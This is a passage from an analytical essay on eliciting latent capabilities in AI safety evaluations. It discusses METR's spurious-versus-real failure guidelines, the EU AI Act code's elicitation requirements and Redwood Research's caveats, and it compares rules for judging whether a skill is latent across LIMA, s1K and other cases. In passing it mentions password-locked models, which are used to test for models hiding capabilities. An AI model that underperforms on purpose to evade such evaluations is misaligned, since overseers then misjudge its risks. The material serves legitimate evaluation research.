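METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines for finding the abilities that someone could reach with "plausible" amounts of further work. Evaluators first give the model basic fine-tuning and tools, then sort its remaining failures into spurious and real ones. This sorting doesn't depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. Spurious failures, such as refusing a task on ethical grounds, don't reflect a lack of capability, so evaluators may fix them or count the run as a success. Real failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept, still count as failures if attempts to fix them on a separate set of practice tasks don't work.

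METR counts a failure as spurious if a "relatively small amount of training data", better supporting software or a bug fix can correct it. METR gives no number for the amount of data, but it requires the same correction to work for nearly all other tasks. If the failure comes from a model's habits, an attentive person without expertise in the subject should also be able to spot and correct it. This is a sensible safeguard against teaching the model the skill, because people can't put expertise they lack into the examples. One of METR's spurious failures is submitting an answer without checking it when the model has plenty of tokens left. Adding "Wait" to s1's reasoning fixes much the same problem, but Gemini's worked solutions would not meet METR's standard for corrections by non-experts.

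METR described its guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. It recommended checking the procedure on a password-locked model.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include fine-tuning. This elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could do and how people are likely to use the model. Evaluation teams must have adequate computing power, staff and time, and the code lists at least 20 business days as suitable in most cases. Google DeepMind's safety paper similarly refers to the effort of a motivated bad actor.

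These requirements set the minimum effort evaluators must make, while the cutoff of 1,000 examples limits how much training counts as elicitation. Stopping at the cutoff would be dangerous because evaluators could miss a skill. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that SFT may need more examples than expected to bring out a skill, and that a model may do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations.

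### Four cases under seven rules

The table applies each rule to LIMA, s1K, RL on one problem, and the ten computed images used to train a network to read digits. Where nobody ran the exact test, the table uses the closest result.

| Rule | LIMA | s1K | RL on one problem | Ten computed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1,000 examples | Latent | Latent | Latent | Latent |
| Few bits with the model, many without it | Latent (roughly 94–188 kB) | Unclear (roughly 0.6–1.2 MB) | Latent (a few kB) | Not latent (few bits either way) |
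| Random examples also work | Mostly | Mostly on MATH500, less on AIME24 | Probably (12 of 14 problems worked) | In part (68.6% from 100 real images) |
| Unrelated examples also work | In part (poems, recipes) | Untested, but LIMO's mathematics helped with science | Yes (a problem about wind helped in all subjects) | Almost certainly not |
| Same examples fail on a weaker model | Untested | Yes, for LIMO's similar set | Often, on other model families | No weaker network to try |
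| Skill extends beyond the examples | Yes | In part | Yes, though some test questions had leaked | Yes |
| Original weights succeed with prompts or many attempts | Largely, with URIAL | Not with a vote over 64 attempts | Yes, with better sampling | No |

The computed images are the only case where the answer is certain. The network started from random weights, so its skill at reading digits was not latent. The example count and the transfer rule both wrongly classify the skill as latent. The limit on bits gives the right answer, but only because it includes the comparison without a model. The images' 7,840 pixel values take up about 31 kilobytes at 32 bits each, less than any estimate for LIMA, so a limit on program length alone would also have classified the skill as latent. But a program can regenerate the random weights from a seed, so the images, the seed and a short training script are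 enough to produce a network that reads digits without a pretrained model.

For s1K, voting over 64 attempts can miss rare successes. A proper test would give the student about 300 attempts at each AIME24 problem it failed before fine-tuning, extend its reasoning as budget forcing does, and check the working behind any right answer.
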